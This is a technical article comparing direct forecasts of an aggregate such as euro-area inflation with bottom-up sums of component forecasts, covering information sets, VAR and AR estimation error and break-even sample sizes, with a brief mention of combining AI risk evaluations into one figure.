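# Forecasting a total directly or adding up forecasts of its parts, and what the choice means for an overall AI risk figure

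## Forecasting the total, or forecasting the parts and adding them up

A forecaster can predict a total, such as national inflation, a company's sales or a region's electricity demand, by modelling it directly or by modelling its parts separately and adding up their forecasts. Economists have debated the two methods for decades. *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components* (Cobb, 2017) reports that the better method for forecasting the total depends on the problem, which gives a forecaster little help in choosing between them.

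Suppose a central bank wants to forecast inflation twelve months ahead. Its staff have 120 months of data on overall inflation and on five price categories: processed food, unprocessed food, energy, industrial goods and services. They can fit one model to overall inflation and use its forecast, or they can fit models to the five categories, forecast each one and add up the results. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, compared these approaches using euro-area data from January 1992 to December 2001. The period was short because the category figures for the euro area were so new.

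### Totals, components and weights

The quantity wanted is the *total*, which economists often call the aggregate. Its parts are the *components*: price categories here, products or countries elsewhere. Each component enters the total with a *weight*, its share. In a consumer price index the weights follow household spending, so a category on which people spend more counts for more. With N components y₁ to y_N and weights w₁ to w_N, the total is

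Y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

For a retailer who counts units sold, every weight is 1 and the total is a plain sum.

Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) has the euro-area figures for October 2026:

| Component | Weight | Annual price rise | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed food, alcohol and tobacco | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.06 points |
| Unprocessed food | 5.1% | 4.6% | 0.23 points |
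| Energy | 9.0% | 21.0% | 1.89 points |
| Industrial goods other than energy | 25.2% | 1.2% | 0.30 points |
| Services | 46.8% | 3.3% | 1.55 points |
| Total | 100% | 4.0% | 4.03 points |

Energy makes up less than a tenth of spending but accounts for almost half of the inflation. A month later, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026), Eurostat's first estimate put the rise in energy prices at 18.1%. Given energy's weight, the slowdown in energy prices alone took about 0.26 points off total inflation, which fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. A forecaster who had predicted the energy figure would therefore have predicted most of the fall in the total. But a three-point error in the energy forecast would add an error of more than a quarter of a point to the sum.

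The components' weights also change. In the years Hendry and Hubrich used to test their forecasts, the weight of energy fell by 6.5% in 1999 and then rose by 3.4% and 5.6%. Anyone who adds up component forecasts needs next year's weights as well as next year's prices, and usually has to assume the weights.

### Direct, bottom-up and top-down forecasts

A *direct forecast* comes from a model fitted to the total. A *bottom-up forecast* is the sum, weighted where necessary, of separate forecasts of the components. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, illustrates why a firm might want the bottom-up version. One product has a rising trend, another sells in a yearly cycle and a third fluctuates around a flat average. Each pattern is hard to see clearly in total sales, but a forecaster who works product by product can give each its own suitable model.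 The drawback is that sales of single products are noisy, and noisy series are harder to model, as OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of another online textbook, warns.

*Top-down* has two meanings. In the strict sense, the forecaster first forecasts the total and then divides it among the components. If a shop expects to sell 1,000 items and red shirts have made up 30% of past sales, the top-down forecast for red shirts is 300. In the loose sense, common in economics, "top-down" means forecasting the total directly. Both give the same forecast for the total, because dividing it among the components doesn't change it.

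"Top-down" can mean forecasting a total directly, or forecasting the total and then dividing it among the parts, and the difference matters when someone reports how accurate a method was. According to OTexts, top-down forecasts based on historical shares tend to do worse than bottom-up ones for individual products because shares change over time. That is not evidence about forecasts of the total. *Hierarchical forecasting for aggregated curves* (2023), a study of day-ahead electricity auctions, gives an extreme example. In simulations with 64 values at the bottom of the hierarchy and only 16 observations, the error measure was 4.32 for bottom-up forecasts and 24,200 for top-down ones. The levels in that hierarchy formed one long vertical chain, so errors in the proportions carried down from each level to the next. A reader who took "top-down" to mean forecasting the total directly would wrongly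 conclude that direct forecasts had failed.

### How this differs from combining forecasts

Forecasters also speak of *forecast combination*, which means averaging several forecasts of the same quantity. If one model puts inflation at 2% and another puts it at 3%, the combined forecast might be 2.5%. Hendry and Clements (2002) discuss why the average can beat each of its ingredients: the models may each capture part of the truth, or one may lean too high and the other too low. (They call this pooling. The word has another meaning in the rest of this subject, where it stands for estimating one set of coefficients from the data of all components together.)

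Bottom-up forecasting adds up forecasts of different quantities, whereas combining forecasts means averaging several forecasts of the same quantity. Averaging a forecast of 18% for energy with one of 3% for services gives 10.5%, which isn't a meaningful figure. When combining forecasts, the forecaster chooses the weights, usually according to how much they trust each model. In a bottom-up forecast, the definition of the total sets the weights, so a forecaster who distrusts the energy model can't simply give energy a smaller weight.

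"Aggregation" can mean combining several forecasts of the same quantity or adding up parts into a total. *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce* (2020) uses "aggregation" for combining several predictors and "aggregated levels" for totals. For forecasts of one week's sales made six weeks ahead, the largest error of the combined forecast was about €2 million, against about €4 million and €5 million for two benchmarks built from single predictors. That result has no bearing on whether to add up forecasts of components. However, a direct forecast and a bottom-up forecast are both forecasts of the total, so a forecaster can average them, and Cobb's method builds on this.

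### Where forecast error comes from

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the *mean squared forecast error*, the average of the squared gaps between outcomes and forecasts. If three forecasts miss by 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6 points, the squares are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.19. The square root, 0.43, is the *root mean squared error* or RMSE, which is easier to read because it is in percentage points again. Because the misses are squared, one large miss can count for more than several small ones.

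Three things produce the error. Some of it is noise that nobody could have predicted from the data available at the time. Some comes from *misspecification*: the form of the model is wrong, or leaves out something useful, so that even unlimited data wouldn't cure it. The rest is *estimation error*, which arises because the forecaster had to work out the model's coefficients from a limited sample. Write Y for the outcome and F for the forecast actually issued. Let B be the best forecast that anyone could make from everything known today, and M the forecast that the chosen type of model would give after unlimited data. Then, with E for the average over many repetitions,

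E(Y − F)² = E(Y − B)² + E(B − M)² + E(M − F)²

The terms on the right are noise, misspecification and estimation error, in that order. The formula is exact if the estimation errors average to zero whatever the current data are. Otherwise, it leaves out a cross term between misspecification and estimation error.

Noise, defined this way, is the same for every method, so the choice between direct and bottom-up forecasting depends on misspecification and estimation error. In *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, Hendry and Hubrich (2011) also found that these two sources make the methods' errors differ, while a sudden shift in the coefficients when the forecast is made changes the accuracy of all the methods but not their ranking.

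Other papers divide the error slightly differently. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012), which deals with adding up over time (months into quarters, for example), splits it into "characteristic" error, which would remain even if the model were known, and estimation error. Estimation error is usually small for a single series with a decent history, but it is often the main part for models of many series at once. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) splits the error three ways and treats misspecification as the bias from forcing one common coefficient on components that behave differently.

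### The bias-variance trade-off

A model that is slightly wrong can forecast better than one that is right, if the right one is hard to estimate. Suppose services prices truly rise by 0.3% a month on average, with random monthly variation whose standard deviation is 0.4 points. One forecaster always predicts 0.2%, perhaps because that is close to the central bank's target. This forecast has *bias*, a steady miss of 0.1. Another forecaster predicts the average of the past months. That average is right in the long run but has *variance*: a different stretch of history would have given a different number. With ten months of data its variance is 0.4² ÷ 10 = 0.016. A third forecaster goes halfway between the two. In squared percentage points, leaving out the noise of 0.16 that all three face:

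| Forecast | Squared bias | Variance, 10 months | Sum, 10 months | Sum, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Average of past months | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 | 0.0013 |
| Halfway between | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 | 0.0028 |

With ten months of data, the fixed guess is more accurate than the unbiased average, and the compromise is more accurate than both. With ten years of data, the average is clearly the most accurate. In this example, bias corresponds to misspecification and variance corresponds to estimation error.

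The noise doesn't change the ranking, but it adds 0.16 to each sum for ten months, which gives RMSEs of 0.412, 0.420 and 0.408. Differences this small are hard to detect in a short record of past forecasts, even when they are real.

### Autoregressions and vector autoregressions

Much of the research on this choice uses two families of model. An *autoregression*, or AR, predicts a series from its own past. As *Autoregressive models*, another textbook chapter, sets it out, an AR of order p is

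y_t = c + φ₁y_{t−1} + φ₂y_{t−2} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + e_t

where c is a constant, the φs say how strongly each of the last p values carries over, and e_t is fresh noise. With c = 0.1 and a single φ of 0.5, a month in which prices rose 0.4% leads to a forecast of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3% for the next month. Feeding the 0.3 back in gives 0.25% for the month after, and the forecasts settle towards 0.2%. An AR of order p has p + 1 coefficients to estimate.

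A *vector autoregression*, or VAR, does this for several series. It has one equation per series, and each equation includes the recent past of all the series. This matters when one component leads another. Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING cited by Xinhua, warned in December 2026 that businesses might be delaying price increases, since higher costs take time to reach consumers. In a VAR of the five price categories, such a delay from energy to services would show up as a coefficient on past energy prices in the services equation. Five separate ARs could not capture this, because each uses only its own category's past prices.

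The coefficients multiply quickly. With K series and p lags, each equation of a VAR has Kp + 1 coefficients, and the whole system has K times as many. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* works through the case of five series and three lags: 16 coefficients per equation, 80 altogether. For the central bank the options look like this:

| Model | 3 lags: per equation | 3 lags: in all | 12 lags: per equation | 12 lags: in all |
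|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AR for the total | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Five ARs, one per category | 4 | 20 | 13 | 65 |
| One VAR of the five categories | 16 | 80 | 61 | 305 |

Twelve lags are a natural choice for monthly data because they cover a full year. But they use up the first twelve months as starting values, which leaves 108 months to estimate 61 coefficients in each equation of the VAR. Hendry and Hubrich limited the lags in their larger VARs with a rough rule that the whole system could have at most half as many coefficients as observations. With five categories and 120 months, the rule allows two lags (55 coefficients) but not three.

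The VAR can represent the most about how the categories interact, but it is also the hardest model to estimate reliably from 120 months of data. The AR for the total has very few parameters to estimate, and it doesn't use any of the information the categories might have added.

### Who has to choose, and in what order

Central banks face this problem every quarter. Under the European Central Bank's guide to its staff projections (ECB, 2016), each national central bank forecasts overall inflation and the same five categories for its own country, month by month over eleven months, and ECB staff add up the countries' forecasts. With 21 member states, that makes 105 category forecasts. *A new model to forecast energy inflation in the euro area* (Banbura, Bobeica and colleagues) splits energy further, into fuels, gas and electricity, because energy is a major source of errors in forecasts of overall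 inflation.

Accuracy is only one reason to forecast the parts. Institutions often have to explain what lies behind their figure, and Cobb notes that a direct forecast is then not an option. A retailer needs product forecasts anyway to order stock, and an energy planner may need regional load forecasts as well as a national one. When the parts are needed for their own sake, the remaining question is whether to also use their sum as the forecast of the total.

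If the models were known exactly, using data on the parts could only help in forecasting the total. In practice the component models have to be estimated, so the forecaster must judge whether there is enough data for the benefit of the detail to outweigh the added estimation error. The forecaster must also judge whether the components' errors will cancel in the sum or accumulate, as when an oil shock hits several categories at once. If neither pure method looks safe, there are compromises, such as adding a few components to the model of the total. The forecaster then needs to test any candidate method on past data. This is harder for risk assessors, because there may be no past outcomes to test against for the rare disasters that worry them most. An AI developer who wants one risk figure from separate tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons must also decide what that figure is a total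 of.

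## What the parts are worth when the models are known exactly

If a forecaster knows the true model of every series, including its coefficients, there is no estimation error and the methods differ only in the data they use. Data on the components can then only help, and the proof is short.

### Why more information cannot hurt

An *information set* is everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Let J be the past of the total and I the past of all the components. J lies inside I, since anyone who knows the components and their weights can compute the total. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is the *conditional expectation*: the average outcome, given what the forecaster knows. Call it F_J for the direct forecaster and F_I for the one who sees the components. The direct forecaster's error splits into two pieces:

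Y − F_J = (Y − F_I) + (F_I − F_J)

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2E[(Y − F_I)(F_I − F_J)], is zero. Someone who has I already knows the gap F_I − F_J, and the remaining error Y − F_I averages zero whatever I contains. If it didn't, F_I would not be the best forecast. That leaves

E(Y − F_J)² = E(Y − F_I)² + E(F_I − F_J)²

The last term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The direct forecast is therefore never more accurate than the best forecast from the component data, at any horizon, and the two are equally accurate only if they are always the same. Hendry and Hubrich, who build on the same split, add that the direct forecast is still unbiased even though it uses less information. Its errors are larger, but not systematically in one direction.

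The proof needs J to lie inside I, and changing weights can break this. *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights* (Lütkepohl, 2010) gives the example of the European Union's unemployment rate, where each country's weight depends on the size of its workforce. Past national unemployment rates alone don't determine the past EU rate, because the workforces have changed too. Lütkepohl adds the total to the joint model alongside the components. The information set then contains the total's past, so the inequality holds again, even if some of the components are missing.

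### The data matter, not the component forecasts

It is tempting to conclude that the forecaster should forecast each component and add up the results. Hendry and Hubrich show that this step is unnecessary. With two components,

E[Y | I] = w₁E[y₁ | I] + w₂E[y₂ | I]

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. On the right, the forecaster predicts each component from all the component data and adds up. On the left, the forecaster predicts the total from the same data in one step. Both give the same number. The gain comes from having the components' past in the information set, so a forecaster who wants only the total can put past component values straight into its equation, a method that Hendry and Hubrich recommend. It also spares the forecaster from modelling every component.

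Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, prove the corresponding result for a hierarchy of any size, which is that the best forecasts based on the same information add up automatically. If a company's product forecasts don't sum to its forecast of total sales, the forecasters used different information or at least one used an imperfect model.

### Three forecasts, and a guarantee for only one

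In practice, few bottom-up forecasts use all the component data for every component. Lütkepohl (1987), in *Forecasting Contemporaneously Aggregated Estimated Processes*, distinguishes three forecasts of the total, which are easy to confuse because two of them are sums of component forecasts:

| Forecast of the total | How the forecaster makes it |
|---|---|
| Joint bottom-up | One model of all components together, such as a VAR; add up its forecasts |
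| Separate bottom-up | One model per component, using only that component's own past; add up the forecasts |
| Direct | One model of the total, using only the total's own past |

The theorem guarantees that the joint bottom-up forecast is at least as good as the other two. It doesn't establish whether the separate bottom-up forecast is better than the direct one, because neither uses all the information that the other does. Each separate model uses data on only one component, and the direct model uses data on only the total.

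A series *Granger-causes* another if its past improves a forecast based on the other's own past. If no component Granger-causes any other, modelling the components separately gives the same bottom-up forecast as modelling them jointly, so the guarantee covers both. This holds even if the components' shocks are correlated within the same month.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. Two components share a hidden factor f, which carries over from one period to the next with a coefficient of 0.6. Each component equals 1 + 0.8f plus its own noise, with variance 1, and the shocks to f also have variance 1. The best direct forecast of the total has an error variance of 4.99. The sum of the best separate forecasts has an error variance of 5.04, so the direct forecast is better even though every coefficient is known. Each component's own noise obscures the factor, but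 some of that noise cancels in the total, which makes the factor easier to estimate. The difference here is only 1%, but with twenty such components instead of two, the same calculation gives the sum of separate forecasts an error variance almost 10% higher than the direct forecast's. A joint model of the components would avoid this loss.

### An example with two components

How much the components are worth depends on how differently they behave. Take two independent components, each an autoregression of order one with a fresh shock of variance 1 every month:

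x_t = a·x_{t−1} + e_t

z_t = b·z_{t−1} + u_t

The total is Y_t = x_t + z_t. Because the components are independent, separate models are as good as a joint one. The bottom-up forecast for next month is a·x_t + b·z_t. Its error is e_{t+1} + u_{t+1}, which has variance 1 + 1 = 2 whatever a and b are.

The direct forecaster needs an equation for Y in terms of its own past. Write L for "one month earlier", so that L·x_t means x_{t−1}. The component equations become (1 − aL)x_t = e_t and (1 − bL)z_t = u_t. Applying both factors to the total gives

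(1 − aL)(1 − bL)Y_t = e_t − b·e_{t−1} + u_t − a·u_{t−1}

The left side contains Y and its last two values. The right side mixes this month's shocks with last month's, and the direct forecaster can't tell e from u. The mixture has variance 2 + a² + b² and covariance −(a + b) with the previous month's mixture, and it is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. Any series with these properties can be written as η_t − θη_{t−1}, where η is a single shock with variance S. The total therefore follows an *ARMA(2,1)*, an autoregressive moving-average model with two lags of the series and one lag of the shock. Hendry and Hubrich obtain the same form for any two components that follow a VAR with one lag.

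Two equations pin down S and θ:

S(1 + θ²) = 2 + a² + b²

Sθ = a + b

Eliminating θ leaves S² − (2 + a² + b²)S + (a + b)² = 0. The larger root is the right one, because it keeps θ between −1 and 1, which lets the forecaster recover past shocks from past totals. Since η is the part of the total that its own past can't predict, S is the error variance of the best direct forecast. For coefficients of 0.9 and 0, the equation is S² − 2.81S + 0.81 = 0, and

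S = (2.81 + √(2.81² − 4 × 0.81)) / 2 ≈ 2.48

| Coefficients a and b | Bottom-up error variance | Direct error variance | Excess of direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 2 | 2.00 | none |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.08 | 4% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 2 | 2.48 | 24% |
| 0.9 and −0.9 | 2 | 3.62 | 81% |

The loss comes from not knowing which component moved the total. Suppose the coefficients are 0.9 and 0, and the total has been zero for a long time and is 3 today. If the 3 came from the component with coefficient 0.9, the best forecast for next month is 2.7. If it came from the component with coefficient 0, the best forecast is 0. The direct forecaster can't tell which, and predicts about 1.6 in both cases. If both coefficients were 0.8, the best forecast would be 2.4 wherever the 3 came from.

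A 4% excess in variance is only a 2% excess in RMSE, so estimation error can erase the advantage of forecasting the parts when the data series is short. The excess can be much larger than in the table when the shocks are negatively correlated. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0, a correlation of −0.5 between the two shocks raises the excess variance from 24% to 69%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 8%.

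Kovtun, Giloni and colleagues (2023), in *Pivot Clustering to Minimize Error in Forecasting Aggregated ARMA Demand*, give a more extreme case. A retailer has three customers. In the first customer's demand, 90% of each shock reverses in the next period. In the other two, 90% of each shock repeats. Forecasting the customers separately gives an error variance of 1.5, and forecasting total demand directly gives 5.63. Total demand itself has a variance of about 5.63, so its own past is almost useless for predicting it, but the customers' separate histories can predict nearly three quarters of its variation. The total's past is so uninformative because the reversals and repetitions nearly offset each other when the customers are added together.

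### When the total's own past is enough

The first row of the table is a case of equality, and Kohn (1982), in *When is an aggregate of a time series efficiently forecast by its past?*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Lütkepohl's version compares how shocks spread. Let w be the vector of weights, Φ(L) the pattern by which a shock to each component spreads through all the components over time, and ψ(L) the pattern by which a shock to the total spreads through the total. The direct forecast and the joint bottom-up forecast are identical at every horizon if and only if

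w′Φ(L) = ψ(L)w′

Under this condition, any shock that raises the total by one point today must lead to the same expected path for the total, whichever component it came from. The condition fails if a jump in energy prices fades within months but a jump in services prices lasts for years.

For independent components, the condition means that all those with a non-zero weight must have identical dynamics. Their shocks may differ in size, but must fade in the same way. Components that influence each other can satisfy it without being alike. Suppose that

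x_t = 0.6x_{t−1} + 0.3z_{t−1} + e_t

z_t = 0.2x_{t−1} + 0.5z_{t−1} + u_t

Adding the two equations gives Y_t = 0.8Y_{t−1} + e_t + u_t. The equations differ, and each component's past affects both components, but the total depends only on its own last value. More generally, the condition is that the components must not Granger-cause the total. This version also covers totals whose weights change.

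Lütkepohl considers these conditions very restrictive and expects component data to help with short-term forecasts in most cases. *Forecasting an aggregate of cointegrated disaggregates* (2000) derives the conditions for components that can each drift without limit but keep a stable long-run relationship. It also proposes a simple test of the conditions, which performed well in simulations.

A direct forecast can be as accurate as the joint forecast only if the two are identical, as the proof above shows. But a direct forecast and a separate bottom-up forecast can have equal mean squared errors while giving different numbers every month, because each uses something that the other lacks. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2009) showed in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?* that Lütkepohl's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for equal mean squared errors.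 They worked out the exact condition for two components whose values depend only on current shocks and those of the previous period.

### Why the gain fades at long horizons

For *stationary* series, which keep returning to a fixed average, component data stop mattering when the forecast looks far enough ahead. For series with a *unit root*, in which a shock is never fully reversed, the gain can last. The simplest such series is the random walk, an autoregression with a coefficient of 1. The two-component example covers both cases if the persistent component has a coefficient of either 0.9 or 1 and the other has none:

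| Months ahead | 0.9 and 0: bottom-up | 0.9 and 0: direct | 1 and 0: bottom-up | 1 and 0: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.78 | 4 | 4.62 |
| 6 | 4.78 | 4.95 | 7 | 7.62 |
| 12 | 5.84 | 5.89 | 13 | 13.62 |

The methods differ only because the direct forecaster doesn't know exactly where the persistent component stands today. With a coefficient of 0.9, this uncertainty matters less the further ahead the forecast looks, because the component's current deviation from its average fades each month. Both forecasts move towards the long-run average, and both error variances approach 6.26, the variance of the total itself. With a coefficient of 1, a mistake about today's level persists in full, so the gap between the error variances stays at 0.62. As a share of the error variance, though, the gap falls from 31% at one month to about 5% at twelve, because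 unpredictable future shocks to the random walk add to the error of both forecasts. So even with a unit root, a forecaster looking a year ahead may find the gain from adding up the parts too small to matter.

### Exponential smoothing

Many firms forecast sales with *simple exponential smoothing*. The new forecast is α times the latest sales figure plus (1 − α) times the previous forecast, where the smoothing constant α lies between 0 and 1. A high α makes the forecast follow recent sales closely.

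Widiarta, Viswanathan and Piplani proved in 2009 that direct and bottom-up smoothing predict the total equally well when all products follow the same moving-average process and the forecaster uses the best smoothing constant for each series. *Non-stationary Demand Forecasting by Cross-Sectional Aggregation* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues, 2015) extends this result to products whose sales have no fixed average. In its model, sales change each period by ε_t − θε_{t−1}, where ε is a new shock and θ is the fraction of the previous shock that reverses. The best smoothing constant is then 1 − θ. If every product has the same θ, the two methods have identical error variances, however strongly the products' shocks are correlated. This is because smoothing is a weighted average, so if the smoothing constant is the same throughout, smoothing the products and then adding them gives the same result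 as adding them and then smoothing, provided that the products' starting values add up to the total's.

When the products differ, the ranking depends on the parameters. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues simulated two products over 1,000 periods, using 700 to set the smoothing constants and 300 to test the forecasts. When the products' shocks were negatively correlated, the bottom-up forecast was usually more accurate, and the direct forecast's error variance was up to about 500% higher. When the shocks were strongly positively correlated and the two values of θ were large and had opposite signs, the direct forecast's error variance was up to 15% lower.

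That 15% comes from misspecification and doesn't contradict the theorem. Neither product's past helps to predict the other's, so with correct models the separate forecasts would be as good as joint ones, and the direct forecast would never win. But a product with θ = −0.9 needs a smoothing constant of 1.9, and the method doesn't allow values above 1. With shocks of variance 1, a correlation of 0.9, and θ values of 0.9 and −0.9, the correct component models give an error variance of 3.80, and the direct forecast gives 3.96. Bottom-up smoothing with its constant capped at 1 gives 4.61, so the direct forecast beats it by 14%. The total needs a constant of exactly 1, so smoothing suits the total but not the product with θ = −0.9.

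Sbrana and Silvestrini (2013), in *Forecasting aggregate demand*, dropped the requirement that the products have the same parameters and allowed them to influence one another. They derived the necessary and sufficient condition for the two methods to have equal mean squared errors, and found that it can hold even when the products' moving-average parameters differ. Otherwise the ranking depends on the parameters, so even a forecaster who knows the true process can't tell which method is better without working out both errors.

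### The first check: do the components behave differently over time?

Before collecting more detail, a forecaster should check how quickly shocks fade in each component, for example by fitting a small autoregression to each and comparing how much of a shock remains after one, three and twelve months. If shocks fade at similar rates and the components don't influence each other with a delay, the total's own past contains nearly all the information useful for forecasting it.

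The direct forecast's excess error also depends on the size of each component's shocks. In the example with coefficients of 0.9 and 0, the excess was 24% when both components had equally large shocks. If the persistent component has a tenth of the other's weight, its shocks to the total are a tenth as large, and the excess falls to about 3%. A component is worth modelling separately if it behaves differently from the rest and also moves the total noticeably.

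Components with similar dynamics can share a model with little loss of accuracy. Kovtun and colleagues constructed demand series for ten customers, in three groups with similar dynamics within each group. With known models, forecasting the ten separately gave an error variance of 21.64, and forecasting the total directly gave 61.39. Adding up the customers within each group and forecasting the three subtotals gave 21.74, while two wrong groupings gave 33.4 and 45.04. They had chosen these series to make the groups stand out, but grouping also worked in a test with twenty series whose coefficients they drew at random. There the error variance averaged 109.4 with the series sorted into four groups, against 102.1 for separate forecasts and 231.3 for the direct one. For the central bank with its five price categories, the useful split may therefore be coarser than the published one. Categories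 whose surprises fade at the same rate can share a model, while energy keeps its own if its surprises fade faster than the rest.

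## What estimation costs when data are short

A joint model of the components is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as a model of the total only when the coefficients are known. When a forecaster has to estimate them, each one adds an amount of error to the forecast that is easy to approximate.

### The price of one coefficient

The smallest possible model predicts the average of the T past values, as in the example of services prices. With noise of variance s, that average has variance s/T, so the forecast has an error variance of s + s/T, or s(1 + 1/T). Estimating one number has cost 1/T of the noise variance. A regression with k coefficients costs about k times as much:

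error variance one step ahead ≈ s(1 + k/T)

To see why, let z be the k predictors on the day of the forecast (a constant and some past values), β the true coefficients and b the least-squares estimates. The forecast differs from the best possible one by (b − β)′z. In large samples the errors in b have the covariance matrix sΓ⁻¹/T, where Γ is the average of zz′. The average squared difference is then s/T times the average of z′Γ⁻¹z. That average equals the trace of Γ⁻¹Γ, which is k because Γ⁻¹Γ is the k × k identity matrix. Each predictor therefore adds the same s/T to the average squared difference, even if it carries no information.

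In a VAR, k is the number of coefficients in one equation and not in the whole system. Every equation has the same predictors, so adding up the least-squares forecasts of the components gives exactly the same number as regressing the total on the past of all the components. The forecast of the total therefore bears the cost of one equation. For the central bank's five price categories, with the first months used up as starting values, the factors are:

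| Lags | Months left | Direct AR: coefficients | Direct AR: factor | Joint VAR: coefficients per equation | Joint VAR: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 2 | 1.02 | 6 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 118 | 3 | 1.03 | 11 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 117 | 4 | 1.03 | 16 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 108 | 13 | 1.12 | 61 | 1.56 |

With one lag, the difference is about 3% of the error variance, or less than 2% of the RMSE. With twelve lags, the joint model's error variance with known coefficients would have to be 28% lower than the direct model's for the two to be equally accurate.

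### Where the approximation holds

The derivation assumes that the data used for estimation are independent of the data used in the forecast. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* points out that the standard results on this kind of error all rest on that assumption, and on estimates that are close to normally distributed around the true values. In practice, forecasters use one history for both purposes. This matters little when T is large, because the forecast uses only the last few observations and the estimates use all of them. The model must also have the right form, with the number of lags fixed in advance. Choosing the lags by looking at the data adds a further error from model selection. The same paper finds that much less is known about this error.

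When k is not small next to T, the approximation is too kind to the large model. There is an exact answer for a regression with a constant whose other predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution:

factor = (T + 1)(T − 2) / [T(T − k − 1)]

For 4 coefficients and 117 months, this gives 1.036, compared with 1.034 from the approximation. For 61 coefficients and 108 months, it gives 2.33, compared with 1.56. Past prices are not independent draws, so 2.33 isn't exact for a VAR either, but a forecaster should expect a figure higher than 1.56.

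Estimation error also changes with the horizon. In an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, a known average and shocks of variance 1, estimating the coefficient from T monthly observations adds 1/T to the error variance one month ahead, 3.9/T six months ahead and 1.1/T twelve months ahead. A small mistake in the coefficient compounds at first, then fades along with the effect of today's value. The unavoidable part of the error variance grows from 1 to 2.59 and 2.76 over the same horizons. With very few observations, the total error variance can even fall as the forecast looks further ahead, as the paper on temporally aggregated processes also found. With ten observations, the approximate total is 2.97 at six months and 2.87 at twelve. An error in the estimated long-run average, however, doesn't fade.

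### How much data a joint model needs

Let s_o be the error variance of the joint model with known coefficients and s_a that of the direct model, and let k_o and k_a be their coefficients per equation. The two forecasts are equally accurate when

s_o(1 + k_o/T) = s_a(1 + k_a/T)

Multiplying by T and collecting terms gives the break-even sample:

T* = (k_o s_o − k_a s_a) / (s_a − s_o)

Below T* the direct forecast is more accurate, and above it the joint one is. Suppose the central bank compares a VAR of its five categories, with one lag, to an AR(1) of overall inflation. Then k_o is 6 and k_a is 2. Set s_o to 1. If the direct model loses 4% with known coefficients, s_a is 1.04 and T* = (6 − 2.08) / 0.04 = 98 months. If it loses 20%, T* = (6 − 2.4) / 0.2 = 18 months. More lags change the answer a great deal:

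| Direct model's loss with known coefficients | 1 lag | 3 lags | 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 398 months | 1,196 months | 4,787 months |
| 4% | 98 months | 296 months | 1,187 months |
| 20% | 18 months | 56 months | 227 months |

A joint model with twelve lags would need about a century of monthly data to recover a 4% loss. The shortest break-even figures are too low, because k is a large fraction of T in those cases. Using the exact factor for independent normal predictors raises one break-even from 98 months to 107 and another from 18 to 27.

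When the two error variances are close, the joint model must reduce the error variance by a share of roughly (k_o − k_a)/T. With five categories, one lag and 119 usable months, that share is 4/119, or 3.4%.

The s_a in the formula must come from the direct model the forecaster actually fits. For the two components with coefficients of 0.9 and 0, the error variance was 2 for the joint model and 2.48 for the best direct model, which uses the total's whole past. An AR(1) for the total has an error variance of 2.68 even when its coefficients are known, and an AR(2) has 2.51. Adding lags to the direct model recovers information but also adds coefficients to estimate. In this example, the VAR of the two components has three coefficients per equation, the same as the AR(2), so the joint model has no extra estimation penalty and there is no break-even sample size.

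### Many small models are not one large model

Five separate autoregressions with twelve lags have 65 coefficients between them, against 13 for one autoregression of the total. The ratio of 65 coefficients to 108 usable months does not mean that the bottom-up forecast must be far noisier.

Let v₁ to v₅ be the shock variances of the components after weighting. Component i has an estimation error of variance v_i × 13/108. If the components are independent, so are their estimation errors, and the variances add:

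(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) × 13/108

The sum in brackets is the shock variance of the total, so the factor for the bottom-up forecast is 1 + 13/108, the same as for a direct model with 13 coefficients. The bottom-up forecast has five estimation errors instead of one, but each has about a fifth of the variance, and they partly offset one another in the sum. Shocks that hit several categories at once complicate this. With equal numbers of lags, estimation error is therefore nearly the same for the direct forecast and the separate bottom-up one, and the choice between them depends on how well each model would do with known coefficients. The joint model is different because each of its equations has many coefficients.

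Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, provide a test. They fitted a VAR with two lags to the growth of the money stock in Germany, France and Italy and used it to generate artificial data, 5,000 samples of each length. They then forecast the total one quarter ahead and chose the number of lags, up to four, with the *Akaike criterion*, a rule that rewards a close fit and charges a penalty for each coefficient. The table shows each method's RMSE as a multiple of the direct forecast's:

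| Method | 50 quarters | 100 quarters | 250 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VAR of the total and the three components | 1.028 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| One VAR of the components, forecasts added up | 0.991 | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Separate ARs for the components, forecasts added up | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.977 |

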